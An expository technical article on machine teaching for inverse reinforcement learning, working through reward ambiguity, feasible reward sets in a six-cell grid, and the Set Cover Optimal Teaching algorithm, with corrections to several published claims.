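# Machine teaching for inverse reinforcement learning, and what happens when the teaching is corrupted

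## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and choosing what to show

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that someone's behaviour serves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Machine teaching, a separate field, starts with a learning algorithm and a desired result, and looks for the training data that will produce that result with the least effort. In machine teaching for IRL, a teacher who knows the reward function chooses demonstrations for a learner who can only infer it. Much the same mathematics applies when the teacher chooses badly or lies, or when an attacker takes the teacher's place.

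People turn to IRL because rewards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and other factors, and a reward function would need an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe that they could specify those weights. People usually teach driving by demonstration instead. A learner could copy the demonstrated actions directly, by supervised learning (behavioural cloning), but blindly repeating the expert's path would not work because the traffic is different on every trip, whereas a reward still applies in traffic that the demonstrator never met.

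### A driver's reward

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each state, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a rule for choosing the starting state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. For a taxi driver, the states might be road segments and the actions the turns available at the next junction. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built an MDP of this kind for the roads around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 segments and 900,000 turns.

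Nobody can estimate a separate reward for each of 300,000 segments from a few trips, so most work on IRL assumes a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of features of the state, such as the type of road, and w is a list of feature weights saying how much each feature is worth. The return of a policy is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. Because the reward is linear, the weights come out of the sum:

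return of π = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature counts, the expected discounted total of each feature along its path. Two policies with the same feature counts have the same expected return whatever the weights are.

Suppose a driver is on a main-road segment and γ is 0.9. She can stay on the main road for two more segments and then take one side street, or turn off at once and take two side streets. Nothing accrues after she reaches the destination. With main-road segments listed first and side streets second, the feature counts are (1 + 0.9 + 0.81, 0.729) = (2.71, 0.729) for staying on and (1, 0.9 + 0.81) = (1, 1.71) for turning off. If her reward is −1 for each main-road segment and −2 for each side street, so that w = (−1, −2), the return is −4.17 for staying on and −4.42 for turning off, so she stays on.

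### One behaviour, many rewards

An observer who sees her stay on the main road, and who assumes that she chose well, learns only that 2.71w₁ + 0.729w₂ is at least w₁ + 1.71w₂. If both weights are negative, this means that her penalty for a side street is at least 1.74 times her penalty for a main-road segment. Weights of (−1, −5) or (−10, −20) explain the choice as well as the true ones do. So do weights of (1, 1), which describe someone who likes being on the road and takes the longer way for that reason. All of these drivers behave alike on this trip, but in a town with a ring road, the driver with weights (1, 1) would keep circling and never arrive.

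Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal (its behavioural equivalence class). This set always includes a reward that is the same in every state, which is useless because it makes every policy optimal and so is consistent with any observed behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore added preferences for choosing a reward from the set. As Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), they looked for a reward that makes the observed action better than the next best by as much as possible, and they penalised large rewards so that only a few states would have a nonzero reward. These are sensible ways to choose among the rewards, though they don't provide evidence about what the demonstrator wanted.

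More observation of the same kind does not remove the problem, because, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. One reason is reward shaping, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) discuss in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If Φ is any function of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the additions telescope along a path. A learner can thus infer a reward that partly reflects the layout of the training environment, and Fu and colleagues show that such a reward can stop producing the right behaviour once the transitions change. A linear reward on a few state features allows less shaping than an unrestricted one, though the driver's weights remain ambiguous.

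### Three kinds of learner

Demonstrations do not determine the reward, so algorithms must choose one, and they do so in different ways. Maximum-margin learners look for weights under which the expert clearly outperforms the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng's version keeps a list of candidate policies. In each round it finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert's feature counts outscore every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls to some small ε. For the driver, starting from the policy of turning off, the first round gives weights of about (0.87, −0.50). The best policy for these weights is to stay on, which matches her behaviour exactly, so the procedure ends. The behaviour is right, but the inferred reward treats the main road as desirable. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge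 that their method need not recover the true reward. They prove that if a policy's feature counts lie within ε of the expert's, its return is also within ε of the expert's, for any true weights of bounded size. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, recast the margin idea as a prediction problem over whole policies. Ziebart and colleagues object that this approach has difficulty when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the rest, which happens often with imperfect demonstrators.

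Bayesian learners keep a probability distribution over rewards in place of a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), combine a prior, which holds whatever the learner believed beforehand, with the evidence of the expert's actions. The evidence enters through a softmax likelihood. Write Q\*(s, a) for the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, under a candidate reward R. The probability of the demonstrations D is then the product, over all demonstrated pairs of state and action, of

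exp(αQ\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ\*(s, b)),

where b runs over all actions available in s. The parameter α, zero or larger, expresses confidence in the demonstrator. At α = 0 every action is equally likely and the demonstrations teach nothing. As α grows without limit, any reward under which a demonstrated action falls short of the best gets probability zero. The table applies the formula to the driver's one choice.

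| Candidate weights (main road, side street) | Return, staying on | Return, turning off | Likelihood of staying on, α = 1 | Likelihood of staying on, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2), the true weights | −4.17 | −4.42 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| (−1, −5) | −6.36 | −9.55 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | 3.44 | 2.71 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (−1, −1.5) | −3.80 | −3.57 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

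With α = 1, a single trip hardly separates the true weights from no preference at all, and it favours an exaggerated dislike of side streets over the real one. The inference therefore depends a good deal on α, whose value the learner generally has to assume.

Maximum-entropy learners assign probabilities to whole paths. In the model of Ziebart and colleagues, a path's probability is proportional to exp(w·f), where f is the sum of the features along the path and w holds the reward weights, so probability rises exponentially with reward. Of all the distributions that match the demonstrator's feature counts, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumptions. To fit it, the learner raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the model predicts, lowers it in the opposite case, and stops when the two agree. Suppose three routes are equally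 good and two of them share their first turn. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action softmax splits its probability evenly between the two turns at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. On 7,403 withheld trips, the maximum-entropy model's predicted route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 77.3% for the softmax model, 75.3% for maximum-margin planning and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. Ziebart and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant, but the gains are small, and predicting routes well is weaker evidence than recovering the drivers' actual preferences would be.

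Fu and colleagues later developed "adversarial IRL" from this method. The name refers to the training procedure, in which a classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's while the policy learns to fool the classifier. Adversarial IRL does not deal with hostile teachers.

### The teacher's problem

In this account so far, nobody has chosen the demonstrations. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the choice can matter, using the example of a learner that has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 from points labelled as below or above it. If the points arrive at random, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 of them to get within 0.001. If the learner can pick the points and ask for their labels (active learning), it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher who already knows the threshold can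 achieve any accuracy with two points, one just below the threshold and one just above.

Zhu and colleagues formulate the general problem on two levels. On the lower level, the learner runs its algorithm on whatever data it receives. On the upper level, the teacher searches possible datasets for the one that takes the least teaching effort and still gives a good enough result. The teacher can also set a limit on effort and look for the best result within it, or minimise a weighted sum of effort and error.

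Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, carried the problem over to rewards. The obvious version would ask for the smallest set of demonstrations from which the learner recovers the true weights w\*, and the ambiguity of IRL rules that out. They ask instead that the learner should *act* well, and measure its policy loss:

Loss(w\*, ŵ) = w\*·(μ(π\*) − μ(π̂)).

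Here π\* is the teacher's optimal policy and π̂ is the policy that is optimal under the inferred weights ŵ. The loss is the return the learner gives up, measured by the teacher's reward. A driver who inferred (−1, −5) would stay on the main road and lose nothing, whereas one who inferred (−1, −1.5), which is much closer to the true weights, would turn off and lose 0.25. The teaching problem is to minimise the cost of the teaching set D subject to Loss(w\*, ŵ) ≤ ε, where ŵ = IRL(D). Cost is usually the number of demonstrated actions or trajectories, though a teacher could also give dangerous ones more weight. Setting ε to zero requires the learner's policy to be as good as the teacher's.

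A learner that settled on the constant reward would regard all policies as optimal, including terrible ones. Brown and Niekum rule this out by assuming that the learner never returns such a reward when a more informative one fits, and they say that all standard IRL methods satisfy this assumption.

Teaching compares with active learning and random sampling in IRL much as it does for the threshold. An active learner chooses the state in which it wants to see the expert act, but without knowing the reward, so Brown and Niekum use optimal teaching as a lower bound on the number of queries that any active method needs. Most IRL algorithms assume a third arrangement, in which demonstrations are independent draws from the expert's policy and the same uninformative trip can recur. Abbeel and Ng proved that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) trajectories are enough for their method in the worst case, where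 k is the number of features, ε the error and δ the failure probability. With two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 175,000 trajectories. The bound is very loose (one trip reveals everything about the driver above, whose route never varies), but it indicates how weak a guarantee is when nobody chooses the demonstrations.

In Brown and Niekum's formulation, the teacher's advantage depends on knowing the true reward, the environment with all its transitions, and the algorithm the learner uses to turn demonstrations into weights. Requiring the teacher to know the reward seems to conflict with the usual reason for using IRL, which is that nobody can write the reward down. Zhu and colleagues partly resolve this by noting that a person may recognise exactly the behaviour they want, and be able to pick representative examples of it, without being able to state its parameters.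 In other settings the teacher does have the reward in explicit form, such as when a robot shows a human what it is going to do. The same can be true in poisoning attacks, which amount to teaching with a different target.

A teacher needs to know the learner's algorithm to choose the right examples. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that fits a line through the origin. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, the teacher can convey a slope of 2 by showing the single point (1, 2). If the learner uses ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates towards zero, with a shrinkage parameter of 1, it would infer a slope of 1 from that point. The teacher has to show (1, 4) instead, which teaches the correct slope even though the point does not lie on the true line. If the teacher is unsure how strongly the learner shrinks its estimates, no finite set of examples will teach the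 slope exactly, although the teacher can quiz the learner along the way and adjust.

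## Which rewards a demonstration leaves open

To choose demonstrations well, a teacher must know which rewards each one rules out. For a linear reward, each demonstration implies a set of inequalities that the feature weights must satisfy, and in a small enough world one can work them all out by hand.

### From an optimal policy to half-spaces

Suppose an agent in state s takes action b once and then follows a policy π. Let μ(s, b) be the feature counts it can expect from s onwards, so that its return under weights w is w·μ(s, b). If π is optimal, no single departure of this kind can pay. So for every state s, every action a that the policy takes there and every alternative b,

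w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Conversely, any weights that satisfy the inequalities make π optimal, because the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, implies that a policy is optimal if no single departure improves it. The inequalities therefore describe exactly the weights under which π is optimal, which form the policy's behavioural equivalence class. Ng and Russell proved this result in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Brown and Niekum restate it for linear rewards.

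Each inequality is a half-space constraint, satisfied only by the weight vectors on one side of a flat surface through the origin. The class is the region where all the half-spaces overlap. It is a cone, meaning that if it contains w, it also contains every positive multiple of w, so demonstrations never determine the scale of a reward. If two actions in some state are equally good for the teacher, Brown and Niekum include the inequality in both directions, so the learner's weights must also make the two actions equally good.

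For an MDP with finitely many states, Ng and Russell's version of the condition uses matrices and needs no features:

(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the rewards of the states, T_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy π, and T_a holds those for action a. The product (I − γT_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under π. The condition therefore requires the next state under the policy to have, on average, at least as high a value as the next state under any other action. The current state's reward drops out because the agent collects it whichever action it takes.

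### Six cells

Brown and Niekum's example is a grid with two rows and three columns. The top left cell ends the episode, the top middle cell is grey, and all the others, including the terminal one, are white. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move off the edge leaves it where it is. Each visit to a white cell earns w₀ and each visit to the grey cell earns w₁, with γ = 0.9. The teacher's policy reaches the terminal cell by the shortest route that avoids the grey cell. The table shows the policy's action in each cell and the feature counts (white, grey) it collects from there.

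| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | terminal: (1, 0) | grey, go left: (0.9, 1) | white, go down: (4.095, 0) |
| Bottom | white, go up: (1.9, 0) | white, go left: (2.71, 0) | white, go left: (3.439, 0) |

The informative choice is in the top right, where the policy goes down and round and the short way leads through the grey cell. The two routes return

- detour: w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) = 4.095w₀
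- short cut: w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀ = 1.81w₀ + 0.9w₁

The detour is at least as good if 2.285w₀ ≥ 0.9w₁, which simplifies to w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. The factor 2.539 is 1 + γ² + γ³. Without discounting it would be 3, because the detour replaces one grey cell with three white ones.

A second inequality comes from the bottom left. Going up at once returns 1.9w₀, while bumping into the wall before going up returns 2.71w₀. The policy goes up at once, so 1.9w₀ ≥ 2.71w₀, which requires w₀ ≤ 0. If white cells had a positive reward, the agent should delay the end of the episode as long as possible.

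The other comparisons add nothing. In the bottom middle, the choice between left and up gives w₁ ≤ w₀, and in the grey cell the choice between leaving and staying gives w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀. Both follow from the first two inequalities. The whole class is therefore

w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀.

If a white cell costs 1, the grey cell must cost at least 2.539, and the policy reveals nothing about how much more.

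This class is specific to one environment. Weights of (−1, −3) and (−1, −4) both lie in it, but if a wall lengthened the detour from three white cells to five, the threshold would rise from 2.539 to 3.786. The short cut would then be optimal under the first reward, while the detour would remain optimal under the second. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses "behaviourally equivalent" in a much stricter sense, under which two rewards must lead to the same optimal policies in every environment and when any task reward is added to both. Only rewards that differ by the same constant in every state meet this definition. Doubling a reward does not preserve equivalence, because it gives that reward more weight relative to the task reward.

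### What one demonstration rules out

A learner rarely sees the whole policy. A few demonstrations give it inequalities only for the states and actions they contain, and the reward weights that satisfy all of these inequalities form the feasible reward set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes this set as all the objectives the expert may be optimising. A new demonstration can only add inequalities, so the set never grows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends this property to several suboptimal demonstrators and gives a condition under which adding another demonstrator is guaranteed to shrink the set.

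In the grid, how much a demonstration shrinks the feasible set depends on where the demonstration starts. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures what remains as the volume of the feasible set among weight vectors of length at most 1. With two weights, this amounts to the share of all directions the vector could still point in.

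| Demonstration starts in | Inequalities | Directions still open |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | w₀ ≤ 0 | 50% |
| Grey cell | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀ | 23% |
| Bottom middle or bottom right | w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0 | 12.5% |
| Top right | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ | 6% |

Brown and Niekum make the same contrast between a demonstration from the bottom middle, which yields only w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0, and one from the top right, which yields the entire class. From the bottom middle, the routes through the left-hand cell and the grey cell are equally long. Avoiding the grey cell adds no steps, so the learner finds out only that grey is no better than white. From the top right, the teacher takes two extra steps to avoid the grey cell, which puts a lower limit on how bad that cell is. This path is the most informative one about the grey cell, although it never enters it. Larian and colleagues note that demonstrations covering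 every state always recover the full class, but full coverage isn't necessary.

The difference can affect policy loss, the return that the learner gives up as measured by the teacher's weights. Suppose the true weights are (−1, −4), and a learner that has seen only the bottom-middle demonstration infers (−1, −1.5). From the top right it will take the short cut, because its weights give the short cut a return of −3.16 and the detour −4.10. Under the teacher's weights, the short cut returns −5.41 and the detour still returns −4.10, so the loss is 1.31. From every other cell the learner acts just as the teacher would. If tasks begin in each of the five non-terminal cells equally often, the average loss is 0.26. If they never begin in the top right, the loss is zero, even though the inferred weights lie outside the class.

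These sets are easy to compute with six cells and a known map, but *Reward Compatibility* shows that a learner cannot estimate the feasible set efficiently when the state space is large, even in MDPs whose transitions and rewards have a linear structure.

### Cells the learner has not seen

The half-space recipe needs some care when a demonstration covers only part of the world. The inequality for an alternative action b contains μ(s, b), which depends on what the agent does after taking b. Brown and Niekum compute μ(s, b) using the teacher's policy, even for cells the learner has never seen the teacher enter.

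For example, the recipe yields only w₀ ≤ 0 from the demonstration from the bottom left, so it keeps weights of (−1, 5). Under those weights, the agent should walk to the grey cell and stay there, collecting 5 at every step, rather than go up to the terminal cell. The recipe misses this because it considers only the teacher's continuation, which leaves the grey cell at once.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, give a definition that avoids the difficulty. Earlier work had required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state. Theirs requires only that it achieve the highest possible return from the states where tasks begin, since behaviour in states the agent never reaches does not affect that return. They prove, for tasks of fixed length, that the inequalities must hold for every policy that agrees with the expert in the states the expert visits, whatever it does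 elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to the grid. One policy that agrees with the bottom-left demonstration stays in the grey cell once it gets there. Under that policy, departing from the demonstration towards the grey cell would return 1.9w₀ + 8.1w₁, against 1.9w₀ for going up, so the demonstration also implies w₁ ≤ 0. The share of open directions falls from 50% to 25%. For the other starting cells in the table, the two methods agree.

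When a demonstration runs to the end of the episode, the recipe never excludes a reward that fits, though it may keep some that don't. If the demonstrated path is optimal under some weights, no departure from it does better, including departures followed by the teacher's own policy. When a demonstration is a single action, the recipe can exclude a reward that fits. For example, a learner that sees only the first move, down from the top right, cannot rule out weights of (1, 0), because under them an agent may go down and then stay on white cells forever. The recipe rules these weights out because it treats the rest of the teacher's path as known.

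### When several policies are optimal

Brown and Niekum base their teaching method on the proposition that any weights in the class of the teacher's policy give zero policy loss, provided that the reward is not the same in every state. If so, the teacher doesn't need to convey w\* and only has to get the learner into the class, which their set-cover algorithm for choosing demonstrations is meant to do.

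They present the proposition as a direct consequence of the definition, but it does not fully follow. Membership of the class makes the teacher's policy optimal under the inferred weights, but other policies may also be optimal, and the learner may follow one of them. The condition about constant rewards removes the extreme case in which every policy ties. In the grid, it excludes only (0, 0), since no other constant reward satisfies both inequalities, and partial ties remain.

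In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), including Niekum, describe the problem in another setting. They want a short test of whether a robot's reward agrees with a human's, and they ask whether it is enough for the robot's reward to lie in the class of the human's optimal policy. Using a similar white and grey grid, they observe that the class includes rewards under which white cells are worth nothing, and that some optimal policies for these rewards differ from the intended one. They also note that rewards on the boundary of the class can have optimal policies that are bad by the human's reward. The loss figures below are derived from the definitions rather than taken from the paper, with (−1, −4) again as the true weights and the top right as the starting cell.

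The first example is the inferred weights (0, −1). They satisfy both inequalities and the reward is not constant, so the proposition implies zero loss. But an agent with these weights only cares about avoiding the grey cell. Its return is 0 whether it walks to the terminal cell or wanders on white cells forever. Under the teacher's weights, wandering forever returns −10. Brown and Niekum assume that an agent with several optimal actions chooses among them with equal probability. Such an agent would wander the white cells, often bumping into walls, until it reached the terminal cell by chance.

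The other case is at (−1, −2.539), on the sloping edge of the class. There the detour and the short cut tie exactly in the top-right cell, and no other cell has a tie.

| Inferred weights | How the learner settles ties | True return | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3) | no ties arise | −4.10 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | as the teacher would | −4.10 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | equal chances | −8.78 | 4.68 |
| (0, −1) | stays on white cells for ever | −10.00 | 5.90 |
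| (−1, −2.539) | equal chances | −4.75 | 0.66 |
| (−1, −2.539) | takes the short cut | −5.41 | 1.31 |

So the proposition is false as stated, and the loss can be large. With equal chances, the learner that inferred (0, −1), which is inside the class, loses more than three times as much as the earlier learner that inferred (−1, −1.5), which is outside it.

Brown and colleagues deal with ties by making the inequalities strict, which is better than assuming that the learner breaks every tie as the teacher would. Their lemma requires w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0 whenever a is optimal under the teacher's reward and b is not. The teacher's policy is then optimal under w, by the policy improvement theorem again, so its action values are the optimal ones. Every action that is suboptimal for the teacher therefore has a value strictly below the best under w, and no optimal policy for w can use it. In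 the grid, the condition becomes w₀ < 0 and w₁ < 2.539w₀. Actions that are equally good for the teacher can still tie under w, which is harmless. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the teacher has two equally good routes, a reward that favours one of them and ranks the other below a bad route violates the condition, but its optimal policy is still optimal for the teacher.

Larian and colleagues still define the feasible set by requiring the demonstrated action to be at least as good as the alternatives, not strictly better. This does not affect their volume measurements, because the boundary, where actions tie, has zero volume. It does matter for a claim about every reward in the set. Demonstrations alone cannot show that an action is strictly better, since an agent that is indifferent between two actions may take either. Strictness has to come from how the learner chooses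 among the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

Some learners avoid ties without needing a special rule. In the limit of full confidence in the demonstrator, the softmax likelihood of Bayesian IRL gives each demonstrated action a probability of one over the number of optimal actions in that state. For the path from the top right, any weights strictly inside the class have a likelihood of 1, and weights on the sloping edge have a likelihood of 1/2. Weights of (0, −1) have a likelihood of 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/144, since the four cells along the path have three, four, three and four optimal actions. A learner that picks the most likely reward will therefore avoid the ties, and one that samples from a continuous posterior will almost never land exactly on the boundary.

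The danger is greater for a learner that accepts any weights satisfying the inequalities, or one that prefers rewards with few nonzero entries, since (0, −1) has only one. Ng and Russell's algorithm prefers such rewards, but it also prefers a clear margin, which counts against (0, −1). Rewards close to the boundary can also cause trouble if the learner plans only approximately. Under (−0.001, −1), which satisfies both strict inequalities, wandering for ever is only 0.006 worse than the teacher's route. A planner that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could therefore choose wandering, with a true loss of 5.90.

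## Finding the smallest sufficient set of demonstrations

In the six-cell grid, a teacher can see that the demonstration from the top right is the one to show. In a larger world, the teacher has to search, and there are too many combinations to try them all. With 81 cells and one demonstration starting in each, there are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible teaching sets, and testing a set means running the learner's IRL algorithm on it. Practical methods therefore build the set greedily, adding whichever demonstration helps most at each step, though they differ in how they measure helpfulness.

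### Shrinking the volume

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, measure the feasible reward set by its volume. Their algorithm samples random weight vectors, with each weight between fixed limits, and calculates the fraction that satisfy all the inequalities from the demonstrations so far. This fraction estimates the feasible set's share of the volume within those limits. In each round the algorithm adds the demonstration that reduces the fraction most, and it stops once the fraction falls below a threshold. If some states have several optimal actions, the algorithm first picks the start state whose demonstrations reduce the fraction most on average, then samples several trajectories from that state and keeps the one that reduces it most.

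With weights between −1 and 1, the top-right demonstration in the six-cell grid leaves 4.9% of the box and the bottom-middle one leaves 12.5%, so the algorithm picks the top right. Cakmak and Lopes found the same pattern on larger maps. In one of their four navigation tasks, dark ground carried a larger penalty than light ground, and the algorithm chose a single demonstration that started where the long light route was only just better than the short dark one. A learner trained on optimal demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to reach a similar performance in two of the tasks, and about 8 times as many in the other two.

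They prove that the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible score. This guarantee makes sense if the score is the volume removed, so that the greedy set excludes at least 63% of the volume that the best set of the same size could exclude. But they define the score as the negative of the remaining volume, and under that definition the theorem would imply that the greedy set leaves less volume than the best set, which is impossible. The proof needs only that a demonstration never excludes more new weight vectors if the teacher shows it later, a property known as submodularity, or diminishing returns.

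### Why a small volume is the wrong target

Brown and Niekum point out that the threshold limits volume, whereas the teacher needs to limit policy loss. In the grid, a threshold of 15% would count the bottom-middle demonstration as sufficient, although a learner shown only that one can still infer weights that send it through the grey cell. With a threshold of 1%, the algorithm would never stop, because even the complete policy leaves 4.9% of the box. The right threshold is different in every MDP, and finding it requires knowing the volume of the behavioural equivalence class beforehand.

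Estimating the volume is also hard when there are many features. Suppose eight features came in four separate pairs, each constrained as tightly as white and grey are in the grid. The class would then fill 0.049⁴ of the box, about six parts in a million. A sample of 100,000 random vectors would contain on average 0.6 vectors inside the class, and often none. Once no sampled vector remains in the feasible set, the estimated volume is zero and no further demonstration can improve it, so the algorithm stops early. Larger samples postpone the problem but take more computing time. Computing the volume exactly is #P-hard, which puts it in a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

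Ties cause a failure that no sample size can fix. If the grid's teacher gave grey and white the same weight, going left and going up would be equally good from the bottom middle. Demonstrating both gives w₁ ≤ w₀ and w₀ ≤ w₁, so the weights must be equal. With two weights this is informative, but with three it leaves a whole plane of candidates, and a plane has zero volume. The algorithm would then measure no remaining uncertainty, even though the third weight could be almost anything. Brown and Niekum give an example in which it stops without any evidence about how red cells compare with grey ones, and without having shown what to do from one of the corners. The greedy rule makes this failure more likely, because once a demonstration passes through a state with a tie, the rule favours a next demonstration that takes the other optimal action there, which reduces the volume to zero at once.

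### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum treat the teacher's task as a set cover problem instead of using volumes. A finite list of half-spaces defines the class of the teacher's policy, and each demonstration supplies some of them. The teacher wants the fewest demonstrations that together supply them all. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has five steps.

1. Compute the teacher's optimal policy and its feature counts μ(s, a) for every state and action. These "successor features" satisfy μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γE[μ(s′)], where μ(s′) is the count from the next state under the policy, so solving one system of linear equations yields all of them.
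2. List the policy's half-space constraints, one for every state s, optimal action a and alternative b. Scale each vector of feature-count differences to length 1, so that duplicates show up and can go.
3. Remove the inequalities that follow from others. For each one, a linear program drops it and looks for the weights that satisfy the rest and violate it by as much as possible. If no weights violate it, it was redundant.
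4. Follow the teacher's policy from every possible starting state for a fixed number of steps, and note which inequalities each trajectory supplies. One trajectory per start is enough if the policy is deterministic.
5. Pick the trajectory that supplies the most inequalities still missing, and repeat until none is missing.

The expensive parts happen once. SCOT solves a single planning problem, to obtain the policy, and never runs the learner.

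In the six-cell grid with a teacher whose weights are (−1, −4), the third step leaves the inequalities w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. The trajectory from the top right supplies both, so SCOT picks it and stops after one demonstration.

Teaching a milder dislike of grey requires more than one demonstration. A teacher with weights (−1, −1.5) takes the short cut from the top right but still prefers white when the routes are equally long. That policy's class is 2.539w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ w₀, which bounds the grey weight on both sides, and no single trajectory gives both bounds.

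| Demonstration starts in | Supplied by a teacher with (−1, −4) | Supplied by a teacher with (−1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ | w₁ ≥ 2.539w₀ |
| Grey cell | w₀ ≤ 0 | nothing needed |
| Bottom left | w₀ ≤ 0 | nothing needed |
| Bottom middle or bottom right | w₀ ≤ 0 | w₁ ≤ w₀ |

SCOT therefore selects two demonstrations, one from the top right and one from the bottom middle or bottom right. One shows that grey is not bad enough to justify a detour, and the other shows that grey is no better than white.

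Brown and Niekum state that SCOT always terminates, but their proof assumes that the teacher can demonstrate every optimal action. The second step lists inequalities for all states, but the fourth can only follow paths from states where episodes begin. If no episode began in the top right, no trajectory of the (−1, −4) teacher would pass through that cell. Nothing would then supply w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀, and the loop in the fifth step would never end, even though the missing inequality would not affect policy loss. The loop would end if the list included only inequalities that some available demonstration can supply, which is how Larian and colleagues define it in their extension of SCOT.

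### How close the greedy set comes to the smallest

Set cover is hard to solve exactly, so the fifth step approximates the solution. Brown and Niekum claim that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations, citing the submodularity of set cover. They appear to apply a standard result to the wrong quantity.

Suppose there are n inequalities to supply and the smallest sufficient set has k demonstrations. Those k demonstrations between them supply whatever is still missing at any stage, so at least one of them supplies 1/k of it or more. The greedy choice does at least as well, which means that after t choices the number still missing is at most

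n(1 − 1/k)ᵗ ≤ n·e^(−t/k).

After k choices, at most n/e of the inequalities, or 37%, are missing. The greedy method therefore supplies at least 1 − 1/e of them, or 63%, with as many demonstrations as the optimum uses. To supply all of them, it has to continue until fewer than one is missing, which the formula guarantees only after roughly k·ln n choices. *Set Cover / greedy algorithm*, from algnotes, gives a sharper bound, in which the greedy set is at most H(d) times as large as the smallest one. Here d is the largest number of inequalities that a single demonstration supplies, and H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, which is about 0.58 + ln d.

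A factor of 0.63 can't apply to the number of demonstrations, since no method can use fewer than the minimum. Greedy covering doesn't guarantee the reciprocal, 1.58, either. Suppose 30 inequalities are arranged in two rows of 15, and one demonstration supplies the first row and another the second, so two demonstrations are enough. Four others supply, respectively, the first eight columns (16 inequalities), the next four (8), the next two (4) and the last one (2). The greedy method first takes the demonstration with 16, because 16 is more than 15. Each row is then missing seven inequalities, so it takes the one with 8, and it continues this way until it has used all four. With longer rows of the same kind, the ratio of the number it uses to the minimum can be made as large as one likes. Brown and Niekum's proof uses no property of MDPs that would exclude such an arrangement. According to algnotes,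 no efficient algorithm for set cover in general can guarantee anything better than a logarithmic factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The correct bound can still be useful. If each demonstration is a single state-action pair and there are four actions, a demonstration supplies at most three inequalities, so the greedy set is at most H(3) ≈ 1.83 times the size of the smallest set.

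The 63% guarantee that does hold is of little use to a teacher with a fixed budget, because the share of inequalities covered is a poor guide to policy loss. In the grid, a demonstration from the bottom left supplies one of the two inequalities. It is consistent with weights of (−1, −0.05), which give grey almost no penalty. Starting from the top right, a learner with those weights would walk into the grey cell and stay there, since receiving −0.05 per step forever gives a higher return than leaving through a white cell. If the true weights are (−1, −4), the learner loses 32.9 even though half of the inequalities are covered.

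### What the learner has to do

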